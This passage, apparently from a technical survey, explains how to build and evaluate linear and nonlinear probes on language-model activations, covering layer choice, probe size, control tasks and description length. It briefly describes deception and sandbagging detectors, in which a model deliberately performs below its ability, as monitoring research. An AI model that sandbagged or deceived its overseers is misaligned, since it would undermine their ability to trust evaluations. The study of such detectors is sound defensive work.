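The best layer's score is partly luck if it comes from the texts used to choose that layer, and the size of this bias can be estimated. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 90% and the test set has 100 texts. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Some layers will score 87% and others 93% by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 96% on average, although no layer is better than any other.

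Real probes at different layers tend to get the same texts wrong, which reduces the bias. If the measured accuracies have a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of their variance is independent between layers, which leaves a standard deviation of 3 × √0.1 ≈ 0.95 points. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would score about 92%. This two-point bias is still as large as the improvements many papers report. With 10,000 test texts, the bias would be only 0.2 points.

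Acharya and colleagues measured the bias on their spelling tasks, with 12 layers per model and about 800 examples per task. They split the examples into three parts and, for each part, recorded the accuracy of the layer that did best on the other two. Reporting the best layer's accuracy instead gave results 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. The bias should be larger with 32 layers and 100 test texts.

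Their correction isn't complete, as they point out. When they chose a layer for the first part, they used its scores on the second and third parts, but the probes behind those scores had been trained partly on the first. The full remedy is nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four into five inner parts, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to choose a layer.
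3. Fit a probe at that layer on all the data except the outer part, and score it on the outer part.
4. Repeat for each outer part and average the five scores.

With 32 layers this takes 5 × (5 × 32 + 1) = 805 fits instead of 160, all on the same saved activations. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. Running step 2 once more on all the data gives the layer for the final probe. With plenty of texts, separate validation and test sets serve the same purpose and take 32 fits.

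Every combination of settings tried counts as a candidate. Three pooling rules and five penalties at each of 32 layers make 480 probes, and chance inflates the best score among 480 more than the best among 32. Large test sets limit this effect. Sadeghi and Becker originally chose the best λ for each layer on the same texts they used to report results. When they chose it on one half of those texts and reported results on the other half, their fixed layer was still within 0.006 of the best layer in every case.

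### Concatenating all the layers

Another option is to avoid choosing. A concatenated probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, and its score is

s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

where h₁ to h_L are the activations of one token at the L layers. This is still a linear probe, but it can use differences between layers. Suppose that, along some direction v, the activation at layer 10 contains only irrelevant variation with a standard deviation of 3. By layer 14, the model has added 2 for positive texts and some fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads v at layer 14 has an AUROC of 0.67, because the old variation is still there. A probe with weights v at layer 14 and −v at layer 10 cancels that variation and reaches 0.92.

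Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used concatenation to predict whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to complete a task. They had each model attempt the tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. The probes read the last token of the prompt, with 900 tasks for training and 2,250 for testing. They also trained probes on the middle and last layers alone. The table gives the AUROCs, with the lookup vector counted as a layer.

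| Model | Layers | Weights in the concatenated probe | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 | 59,392 | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 94,720 | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 135,168 | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41 | 209,920 | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65 | 332,800 | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 663,552 | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

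The concatenated probe beat the better of the two single-layer probes by 0.024 to 0.033 in every model, which is more than the differences among good layers in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep. But the comparison included only the middle and last layers, and the best single layer may be a different one.

Sun and colleagues used an L2 penalty of λ = 10,000 throughout, which may also have favoured concatenation. If 29 layers contain equally useful entries, a concatenated probe can reach the same score as a single-layer probe with weights 29 times smaller. The sum of their squares is then also 29 times smaller, so the same λ restrains a single-layer probe far more. Raising λ to 100,000 for the concatenated probes lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.022, depending on the model. Too strong a penalty could therefore explain a good part of the gap in some models, though probably not in Llama-3.3-70B, where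 the drop was smallest. A fair comparison would tune λ separately for each probe.

Concatenation multiplies the number of weights by the number of layers, but the added computation is small. Sun and colleagues measured less than 0.7 milliseconds per task, compared with 10–100 milliseconds for the model to read the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one token takes about 135,000 multiplications instead of 4,096. Training takes more memory. The activations for only 900 tasks on the 70-billion-parameter model take up about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a probe that reads many tokens per text would need far more. A monitoring system also has to collect activations at every layer, and it can't produce a score until the last layer has run.

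### Averaging one probe per layer

A less flexible way to combine layers is to fit an ordinary probe at each one and average the scores:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L) / L

The averaged probe is a concatenated probe whose weights come from separate fits, so it has the same number of weights. Each fit involves only 4,096 of them on Llama-3-8B and so takes less memory. However, separate fits can't learn to subtract one layer from another. In the example with layers 10 and 14, averaging can't produce the −v that cancels the old variation.

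What averaging can do is reduce noise that differs between layers. If the noise in each layer's score has variance σ² and any two layers' noise has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

Averaging the scores of probes from 16 layers, each with an AUROC of 0.90, would raise the AUROC to about 0.96 if the scores have a within-class correlation ρ of 0.5, but only to 0.91 if ρ is 0.9. The smaller gain seems more likely because neighbouring layers share most of their content. Sun and colleagues didn't include averaging in their comparison. One can estimate ρ from validation scores, separately within each class, before deciding whether to average.

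Activations grow with depth, so the late layers may dominate an average of probe scores unless each layer's scores are first divided by their standard deviation. It's also best to average only the layers where performance plateaus, because a layer whose probe performs near chance mostly adds noise. Larger probes can learn how much weight to give each layer, but they are no longer linear.

### Attention output or residual stream

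Within a layer, a probe can read the residual stream or only what one component adds to it, such as the attention output. The attention output contains what the layer copied from earlier tokens. It leaves out what other layers added, which may remove a useful signal or a distracting one.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) compared the two sites in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hatred, using ten harmful prompts per kind and ten harmless ones. For the outside test, they used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 maths problems from GSM8K, and classified a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it.

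| Site | Accuracy on held-out data | Accuracy on the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The first difference is negligible. The second is larger, but an accuracy of 0.65 at one layer, measured on 200 prompts, has a standard error of 0.034. Both outside scores are also poor, since labeling every prompt harmless would score 0.50. Each probe was trained on only 20 prompts, so the results may depend heavily on which prompts were chosen. These results aren't enough reason to prefer the attention output in general.

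The attention output has as many entries as the residual stream, so a probe trained on it is no larger. But searching both sites doubles the number of candidates, and some researchers fit a probe to each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the one that scores best on a small validation set may do so largely by chance. The residual stream is a sensible default, and the attention output is worth trying if there is enough validation data to confirm a gain.

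### Whether the best layer stays the best

A layer chosen on one dataset may not be the best for another. In Shah and colleagues' outside test, the attention-output probes classified the maths problems as harmless with similar accuracy at most layers. They detected the HarmBench requests well in the middle layers but missed more in the earliest and latest layers. Someone who looked only at the maths problems would conclude that almost any layer works.

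Part of this contrast may come from the cut-off. All the GSM8K prompts are harmless and all the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so a probe that flags fewer prompts does better on GSM8K and worse on HarmBench, however well it ranks them. An AUROC over both sets together would separate the effect of the cut-off from differences in ranking.

In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, the best layer for Llama also depended on the concept: layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 28 for "unknown". But using layer 14 for both lowered the score by only 0.006. The best layer can therefore differ widely between datasets with almost no loss from using the same layer for both, as long as the curve is flat on both datasets. Curves measured on held-out texts from the training source can't show whether the curve is also flat on new kinds of text. Bajwa and Poesio chose all their layers using such held-out texts and didn't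 report whether another layer would have done better on the outside tests.

One can guard against this by using two or more validation sets of different kinds and choosing the layer whose lowest score is highest. If layer 12 has AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.80 on two sets and layer 16 has 0.96 and 0.88, layer 16 is the better choice because its lowest score is higher.

### A sequence to follow

1. Set aside the test texts before fitting anything, and keep both members of each pair together. Collect validation texts from at least one source that resembles the intended use.

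2. Run the model once over the texts and save the residual stream at about ten depths, from an eighth to seven-eighths of the way up. Fit the probe you intend to use at each depth, with its penalty tuned separately.

3. Take the layer about 44% of the way up as the starting choice. Replace it only if another layer is clearly better on validation texts. To judge this, count the texts on which the two probes disagree. If the new layer is right on six of them and the old one on three, out of 100 texts, the lead is 3 points with a standard error of about 3, so keep the starting choice.

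4. If several layers are equally good, prefer the earliest for a probe that must act before the model answers. Otherwise prefer one in the middle of the plateau, where a small shift in the curve does least harm.

5. If the score is still too low, try concatenation, then the attention output. Keep either only if it beats the best single layer on the validation texts by more than the noise.

6. Refit the chosen probe, set its cut-off on validation texts and score it once on the test texts. With only a few hundred labelled texts, use nested cross-validation instead of a fixed split. Report how many layers, sites and penalties you tried, along with the scores at all the layers.

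## How small a probe can be

A probe can score well because the model has made a concept easy to read from the activations, or because the probe itself computes the concept from simpler information. Suppose the activations at some layer recorded only the current word. A probe with enough parameters could still learn each word's usual part of speech from its training labels, such as noun for "table" and verb for "eat". It would tag most words correctly even though the model had done nothing to mark nouns and verbs.

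Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that this can happen with any task if the activations preserve the text and the probe has enough capacity and training data. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Memorising whole texts doesn't help a probe for ambition, because the test texts are new to it. But it can learn a score for each word, which is how the probe on averaged lookup vectors reached 87%. That is acceptable if the goal is only to catch ambitious texts, but finding out what the model represents requires limiting, or at least measuring, how much the probe learns by itself.

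### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy, which is to use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about the label T that the activation R removes:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

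H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing it. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data, in bits per label, is at least as high in expectation. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the label, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. For parts of speech in English, H(T) was 3.61 bits per word and the best probe tested on Google's BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least about 3.38 bits. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the concept or the probe learned it, since a probe can learn only from what the activations contain.

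If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, researchers would learn something about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the model. They conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, though they don't offer a measure.

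Their own experiments show that ease of extraction matters. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Yet in six of eleven languages, the best of 50 probes did slightly worse on BERT than on fastText. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits on BERT and 0.23 on fastText. With limited training data, even a strong probe can fail to find information that the activations contain.

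Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between what the activations encode and what the probe learns. The loss splits into separate parts:

probe's loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + probe's own error

A change in the loss can come from the activations or from the probe. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether to prefer simple probes.

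Pimentel and colleagues are right that a linear probe's failure doesn't show that information is missing, as with the Othello probes that couldn't tell black from white. But a simpler probe gives better evidence of what the model has done with a text. A strong probe's success is weak evidence of this, because a classifier trained on the text itself could have succeeded too.

### Control tasks and selectivity

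Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a control task on which knowledge of grammar is useless. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in news text. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever that word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every training and test sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

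They ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with 1,024 numbers per activation. The last three rows show smaller probes chosen for their selectivity.

| Probe | Weights | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1.07 million | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 2.07 million | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
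| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 10,700 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 10,700 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 10,800 | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The probe with one large hidden layer has 23 times as many weights as the linear probe. It scores 0.1 points higher on the real task and over 21 points higher on the control task, so its small lead on parts of speech could easily come from memorising words. The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor measure of capacity. The squeezed linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer of 10 units have the same number of weights, but their accuracies on the control task differ by almost 17 points.

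A more selective probe can be less accurate. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 92.3% and a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler probe had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6. Choosing by selectivity alone would give up 3.3 points of accuracy that may reflect real structure in the activations.

The two sides also interpret the same mistakes differently. The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signals for "plural" and "name" in a way the model doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less misleading overall. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when knowing a language involves memorising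 words.

A more serious objection is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the same control task on GPT-2 before and after resetting all its weights to random values. Control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. The probes and the random tags were the same, so the drop must come from the activations, which made words harder to tell apart after the reset.

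A method can therefore have low selectivity because it reads activations well. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a prefix to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. It had the highest control accuracy (74.5%) and the lowest selectivity of the three methods. The real task with the reset model, however, suggests that it learned the least by itself. It scored 13.1% there, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8%.

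Selectivity remains useful for comparing probes on the same activations, as in the table, but comparing layers is harder. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is more accurate because word identity is easier to access there. That is plausible, but we can't tell from these numbers alone which layer represents parts of speech better.

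### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender uses a probe to compress the labels into as few bits as possible. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.32 bits for 0.8 and 3.32 bits for 0.1.

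The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online version of the method, both sides train it as they go:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses the probe to compress the next block.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until no labels are left.

With t₁ labels in the first block and K possible labels, the total is

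description length = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

Take 1,000 yes/no labels, which cost 1,000 bits without a probe.

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.45 | 90 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.35 | 210 |
| Total: 1,000 | | | 460 |

Another probe that learns more slowly might need 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.35 bits per label in the four blocks, for a total of 100 + 95 + 160 + 210 = 565 bits. Both probes end at 0.35 bits per label, so they would score the same on a test after training, but the slower one needs 105 more bits in total. Description length is closely related to the area under a learning curve, so anyone who has trained probes on growing samples, as Checkervarty did, can estimate it with little extra work.

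Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Description length, real task | Description length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
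| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. Description length still separated the two tasks, because the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, but their description lengths remained clearly different.

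In another version of the method, the sender transmits the probe's weights along with the labels. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits. Training removes units that take more bits than they save, so researchers don't have to choose the probe's size in advance. A probe on layer 1 of the language model started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 55 and 35 units for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control task.

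### Accuracy against complexity

The number of bits needed to send a probe's weights depends on an assumption about which weights are likely. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) objected in *Pareto Probing* that one can choose this assumption to favour almost any probe. They recommend keeping accuracy and complexity separate and plotting one against the other for many probes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If three probes have complexities of 10, 50 and 60 and accuracies of 80%, 88% and 85%, the third is not Pareto optimal, because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it gives a summary score.

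Their experiments show problems with optimising a probe only for accuracy or only for simplicity. Choosing the strongest probe is a problem because the sentence already contains all the information. Choosing the simplest favours vectors that only identify the word, because word identity is the most useful fact for guessing a part of speech. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, these vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of probe complexity when the researchers measured complexity by the size of the weights.

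The team, which includes Pimentel and others who argued for strong probes, blames the task. Looking up each word's label from the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech right. On full sentence parsing, which requires context, BERT's area was 0.57 in English and fastText's was 0.40. The ambition dataset has a similar weakness, since word scores alone reach 87%. A harder dataset might therefore reveal more about the model than a smaller probe would.

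Some researchers have measured a probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix, but a linear probe for a yes/no concept has only one row of weights, so its rank is always 1. Counting the activation entries that the probe uses doesn't work well either. Suppose a probe reads only the first entry of (h₁, h₂), so w = (1, 0). Another model could store the same information as (h₁ + h₂, h₂) and adjust its output weights to produce identical text. For that model, the probe w = (1, −1) gives the same scores but uses two entries.

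*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses this point to argue for linear probes. It proves that, under mild conditions, the final-layer activations of two models with identical output scores differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to give the same probe scores after any such change. Among families of weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions, only polynomials up to some degree can do this, and linear probes are the degree 1 case. Moving to degree 2, which adds squares and products of two activation entries, raises the number of coefficients on Llama-3-8B from 4,097 to about 8.4 million. The proof covers only the final layer, and it doesn't show that any given concept is linear.

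### The Toronto size test

Abdelwahab and colleagues varied the size of their probes by compressing the activations first. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping the first k directions p₁ to p_k turns an activation into k numbers, and the probe needs only k weights:

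s = a₁(p₁·h) + … + a_k(p_k·h) + b

They computed the components from their unlabelled templates, so the compression couldn't use any information about the labels. The table gives the accuracy for ambition on the last token.

| Model | Layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (4,096) | 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| | 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
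| | 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B (2,304) | 1 | 63% | 73% | 81% | 84% |
| | 15 | 77% | 80% | 83% | 91% |
| | 26 | 74% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (896) | 1 | 65% | 67% | 74% | 69% |
| | 15 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 89% |
| | 24 | 75% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

Limiting the probe's size raises the error rate considerably at the middle layers, although the team concludes that it "does not significantly impact performance". At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, cutting the probe from 4,096 weights to 80 raises the error rate from 9% to 20%, and for democracy from 4% to 20%. The loss is smaller at the last layer, where probes with 80 weights reach 87–92% accuracy for the four concepts and the full probes reach 92–95%. This may be because the concepts in Llama line up better with the main directions of variation near the output.

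The 80-weight probe beats the full one in a few cases, all at layer 1. For ambition, it leads by one point in Llama and five in Qwen. For democracy, it leads by eleven points in Qwen, slightly more than in Llama, where the lead mentioned earlier came from how training fitted the full probe. The smaller probe may do better because principal components are uncorrelated, which makes fitting by small steps easier.

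A probe with 80 weights can't memorise thousands of labels, so its accuracy must come from a pattern in the activations that is easy to extract. That pattern could still be word choice or another shortcut. Compression may also lower accuracy by discarding directions that contain real information about ambition, so a drop doesn't show that the full probe "learned the task".

The figure of 80 also counts only the weights fitted to labels. The components contain another 80 × 4,096 = 327,680 numbers. Multiplying the weights by the components gives a single direction, but it has 4,096 entries, as many as an ordinary probe has, so the small probe isn't faster to run.

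### What random labels can measure

In a second control, Abdelwahab and colleagues gave the training and validation texts random labels, trained new probes and scored them on the test texts, which kept their true labels. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. They take this result, along with the size test, as evidence that their probes don't learn the concepts on their own.

But any classifier would score about 50% on this test, even a huge network that memorised every training label. The random labels have nothing to do with ambition, so learning them doesn't help to predict the true labels of new texts. The test therefore can't show whether a probe has little capacity or a lot.

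Control tasks avoid this problem by scoring the probe on the same random rule it trained on. The word "cat" has the same arbitrary tag in the training and test sentences, so memorising the tag improves test accuracy. *Pareto Probing* includes another method, which shuffles the labels of individual words and measures accuracy on the training data.

| Test | What gets a random label | Labels used for scoring | Score of a perfect memoriser |
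|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto control | Each training text | True labels of new texts | About 50% |
| Control task | Each distinct word | The same random labels, in new sentences | Near 100% on words seen in training |
| Shuffled labels | Each occurrence of a word | The same shuffled labels, on the training data | 100% |

If activations have no special arrangement, a linear classifier can usually fit random labels perfectly on up to about twice as many examples as it has parameters. For the full probe on Llama-3-8B, that limit is about 8,200 texts, and the ambition training set has about 8,300. The full probe could therefore memorise nearly all the random labels, given enough training, and still score 50% on the Toronto control. With 80 components, the limit is about 160 texts. An 80-component probe fitted by least squares to 8,300 random labels would get only about 54% of them right.

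*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives a general bound on a probe's training accuracy when the labels are random and the activations contain no information about them. The accuracy can exceed 50% by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N), where P is the number of bits the probe's parameters can hold and N is the number of examples.

The Toronto team also trained probes on activations from random input tokens and tested them on the real texts. This control has the same flaw, because the training activations are unrelated to their labels. Both controls would reveal some errors, such as true labels leaking into training, but they don't measure probe capacity.

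Hewitt and Liang's control task is hard to build for ambition. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of single words and is less straightforward to extend to whole sentences. A word recurs in many sentences, so its random label can carry over to the test set, but each text in the ambition dataset occurs only once. The researchers could instead shuffle the labels and measure training accuracy. They would have to switch off early stopping, which halts training before the probe has memorised much. They could then plot the training accuracy on shuffled labels beside the test accuracy on true labels for 20, 40, 80 and all components. Training a probe on the true labels with a copy of Llama whose weights have been randomly reset would show how much the probe can do without anything the model learned.

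### Choosing which components to keep

The Toronto test keeps the components with the most variation, which may not be the ones that contain the concept. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested how much the choice of components matters. They trained deception probes on role-plays, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on three other kinds of deception. For each kind, they searched the top 100 components of the role-play activations for a small set that works on the new data.

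The search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the AUROC on the new data, stopping when no addition raises it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights still come only from role-plays. The researchers chose the components on four-fifths of the new data and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. On average, the search kept 8 to 15 components. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the tests, one on reports by a model that has traded on inside information and one on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

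| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 entries, trained on role-plays | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model, trained on role-plays | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 14–15 components chosen by the search, trained on role-plays | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 components, trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained on role-plays performs nearly as well as one trained on the new data if it uses the right components. In the third test, where a model confirms or denies an insider trade, the full probe already scored 0.874, so there was less room for improvement.

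Finding the right components without labels from the new data is much harder. Choosing those that vary most matched the search only on that easier test, and choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all the entries. Even when Yoo and Skapars ranked the components by their weights in a probe trained on the new data, then refitted the weights on role-plays, the resulting probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but be higher for deceptive replies in one and for honest replies in the other, which would explain this result.

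The most successful method without the new labels used a language model to judge each component. The model read the role-plays that scored highest and lowest on the component, described how they differed and rated how well that difference should carry over to other settings. For insider trading reports, using the 19 components that got the top rating in two runs closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. These results come from one layer of one model and one training set, so the judge may do better or worse elsewhere.

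The number of weights also leaves out the information needed to choose the components of such a small probe. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components out of 100, so specifying one set takes about 55 bits. In the search, that information came from labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer often won't have.

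## When a larger or nonlinear probe detects more

A small probe's success is easier to interpret, but someone monitoring a model may care more about accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish two ways to enlarge a probe. One is to give it more capacity, so it can fit a more complicated function to the same activation. The other is to widen its input span, so it takes activations from more tokens or layers. Parameter count doesn't distinguish the two, because a linear probe on concatenated layers has many more weights but still computes only a weighted sum.

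### A concept that no weighted sum can read

FIBS includes follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" Suppose an activation has two entries, where x₁ is 1 if the earlier answer was deceptive and x₂ is 1 if the reply to the follow-up is "No".

| Earlier answer | Reply | x₁ | x₂ | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | 0 | 0 | No |
| Honest | No | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
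| Deceptive | No | 1 | 1 | No |

The reply is false when exactly one entry is 1, a pattern called exclusive or. A linear probe with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the false replies, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. For the true replies it would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These two sums contradict each other, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. The difference of means also fails, because both classes average (0.5, 0.5).

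A single squared term separates the false replies from the true ones. The score (x₁ − x₂)² − 0.5 is 0.5 for both false replies and −0.5 for both true ones.

This limit applies only while the two facts are in separate entries. If an earlier layer has combined them and stored the result along a separate direction, a linear probe can detect it. That seems to happen often. Linear probes on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, averaged an AUROC of 0.923 on held-out FIBS conversations.

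### Multilayer probes

A multilayer probe puts a small neural network between the activation and the score:

s = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of W defines one hidden unit. Two units are enough for the example above: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5. A probe with m hidden units has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters. With 256 units and 4,096 activation entries, that is 1,049,089 parameters, 256 times as many as a linear probe has. Fitting the larger probe is not a convex problem, so different starting weights can lead to different probes.

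With modest amounts of data, a larger or nonlinear probe often detects a concept no better than a linear one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes/no datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. They trained five kinds of probe on the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B, using up to 1,024 examples per dataset. Logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than multilayer probes, boosted decision trees, nearest neighbours or regression on principal components.

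### Polynomials that stop early

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with products of activation entries. A weight for every pair of the 5,376 entries in a Gemma-3-27B activation would take 29 million parameters, and every triple 155 billion. They build each higher term from only 64 directions:

s = b + w·z + Σₖ [λₖ,₁(uₖ,₁·z)ᵏ + … + λₖ,₆₄(uₖ,₆₄·z)ᵏ], for k = 2 to n

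Here z is the average activation over the prompt. Each degree above the first adds 344,128 parameters, so a polynomial of degree 5 has 1,381,889, while the linear probe has 5,377. The (x₁ − x₂)² in the earlier example is one such term, with k = 2 and u = (1, −1).

Oldfield and colleagues call this a truncated polynomial classifier, because it still works when cut off after any degree. Training fits the linear probe first and freezes it, then fits and freezes each higher-degree term in turn. In use, the classifier can stop as soon as the estimated probability is clearly high or low, and compute higher terms only for uncertain prompts. They report that this often matches the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The average stays that low only if nearly every prompt stops at the first term. If 5% went through all five degrees,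 the average would be about 74,000 parameters, or 14 times the linear probe's.

The training data came from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and the test set had about 1,700 prompts. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
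|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Second-degree term only | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Multilayer | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scores 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. These differences are small for a test set of this size, and the choice of layer can matter as much. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe at layer 10 scored 85.23, while the polynomial probe at layer 16 scored 84.94.

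The results on other datasets are more encouraging. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the polynomial probe on Gemma-3-27B caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts and flagged 8.0% of the others, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and flagged 12.5%. Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the choice of cut-off can't explain an improvement in both. This comparison covers only one layer of one model, though.

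### Kernel probes

A kernel probe scores an activation by how similar it is to each training example. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses a version called a recursive feature machine, which also learns what should count as similar. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) gives the formula for the similarity of two activations x and z:

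K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

L is a constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score of a new activation x is

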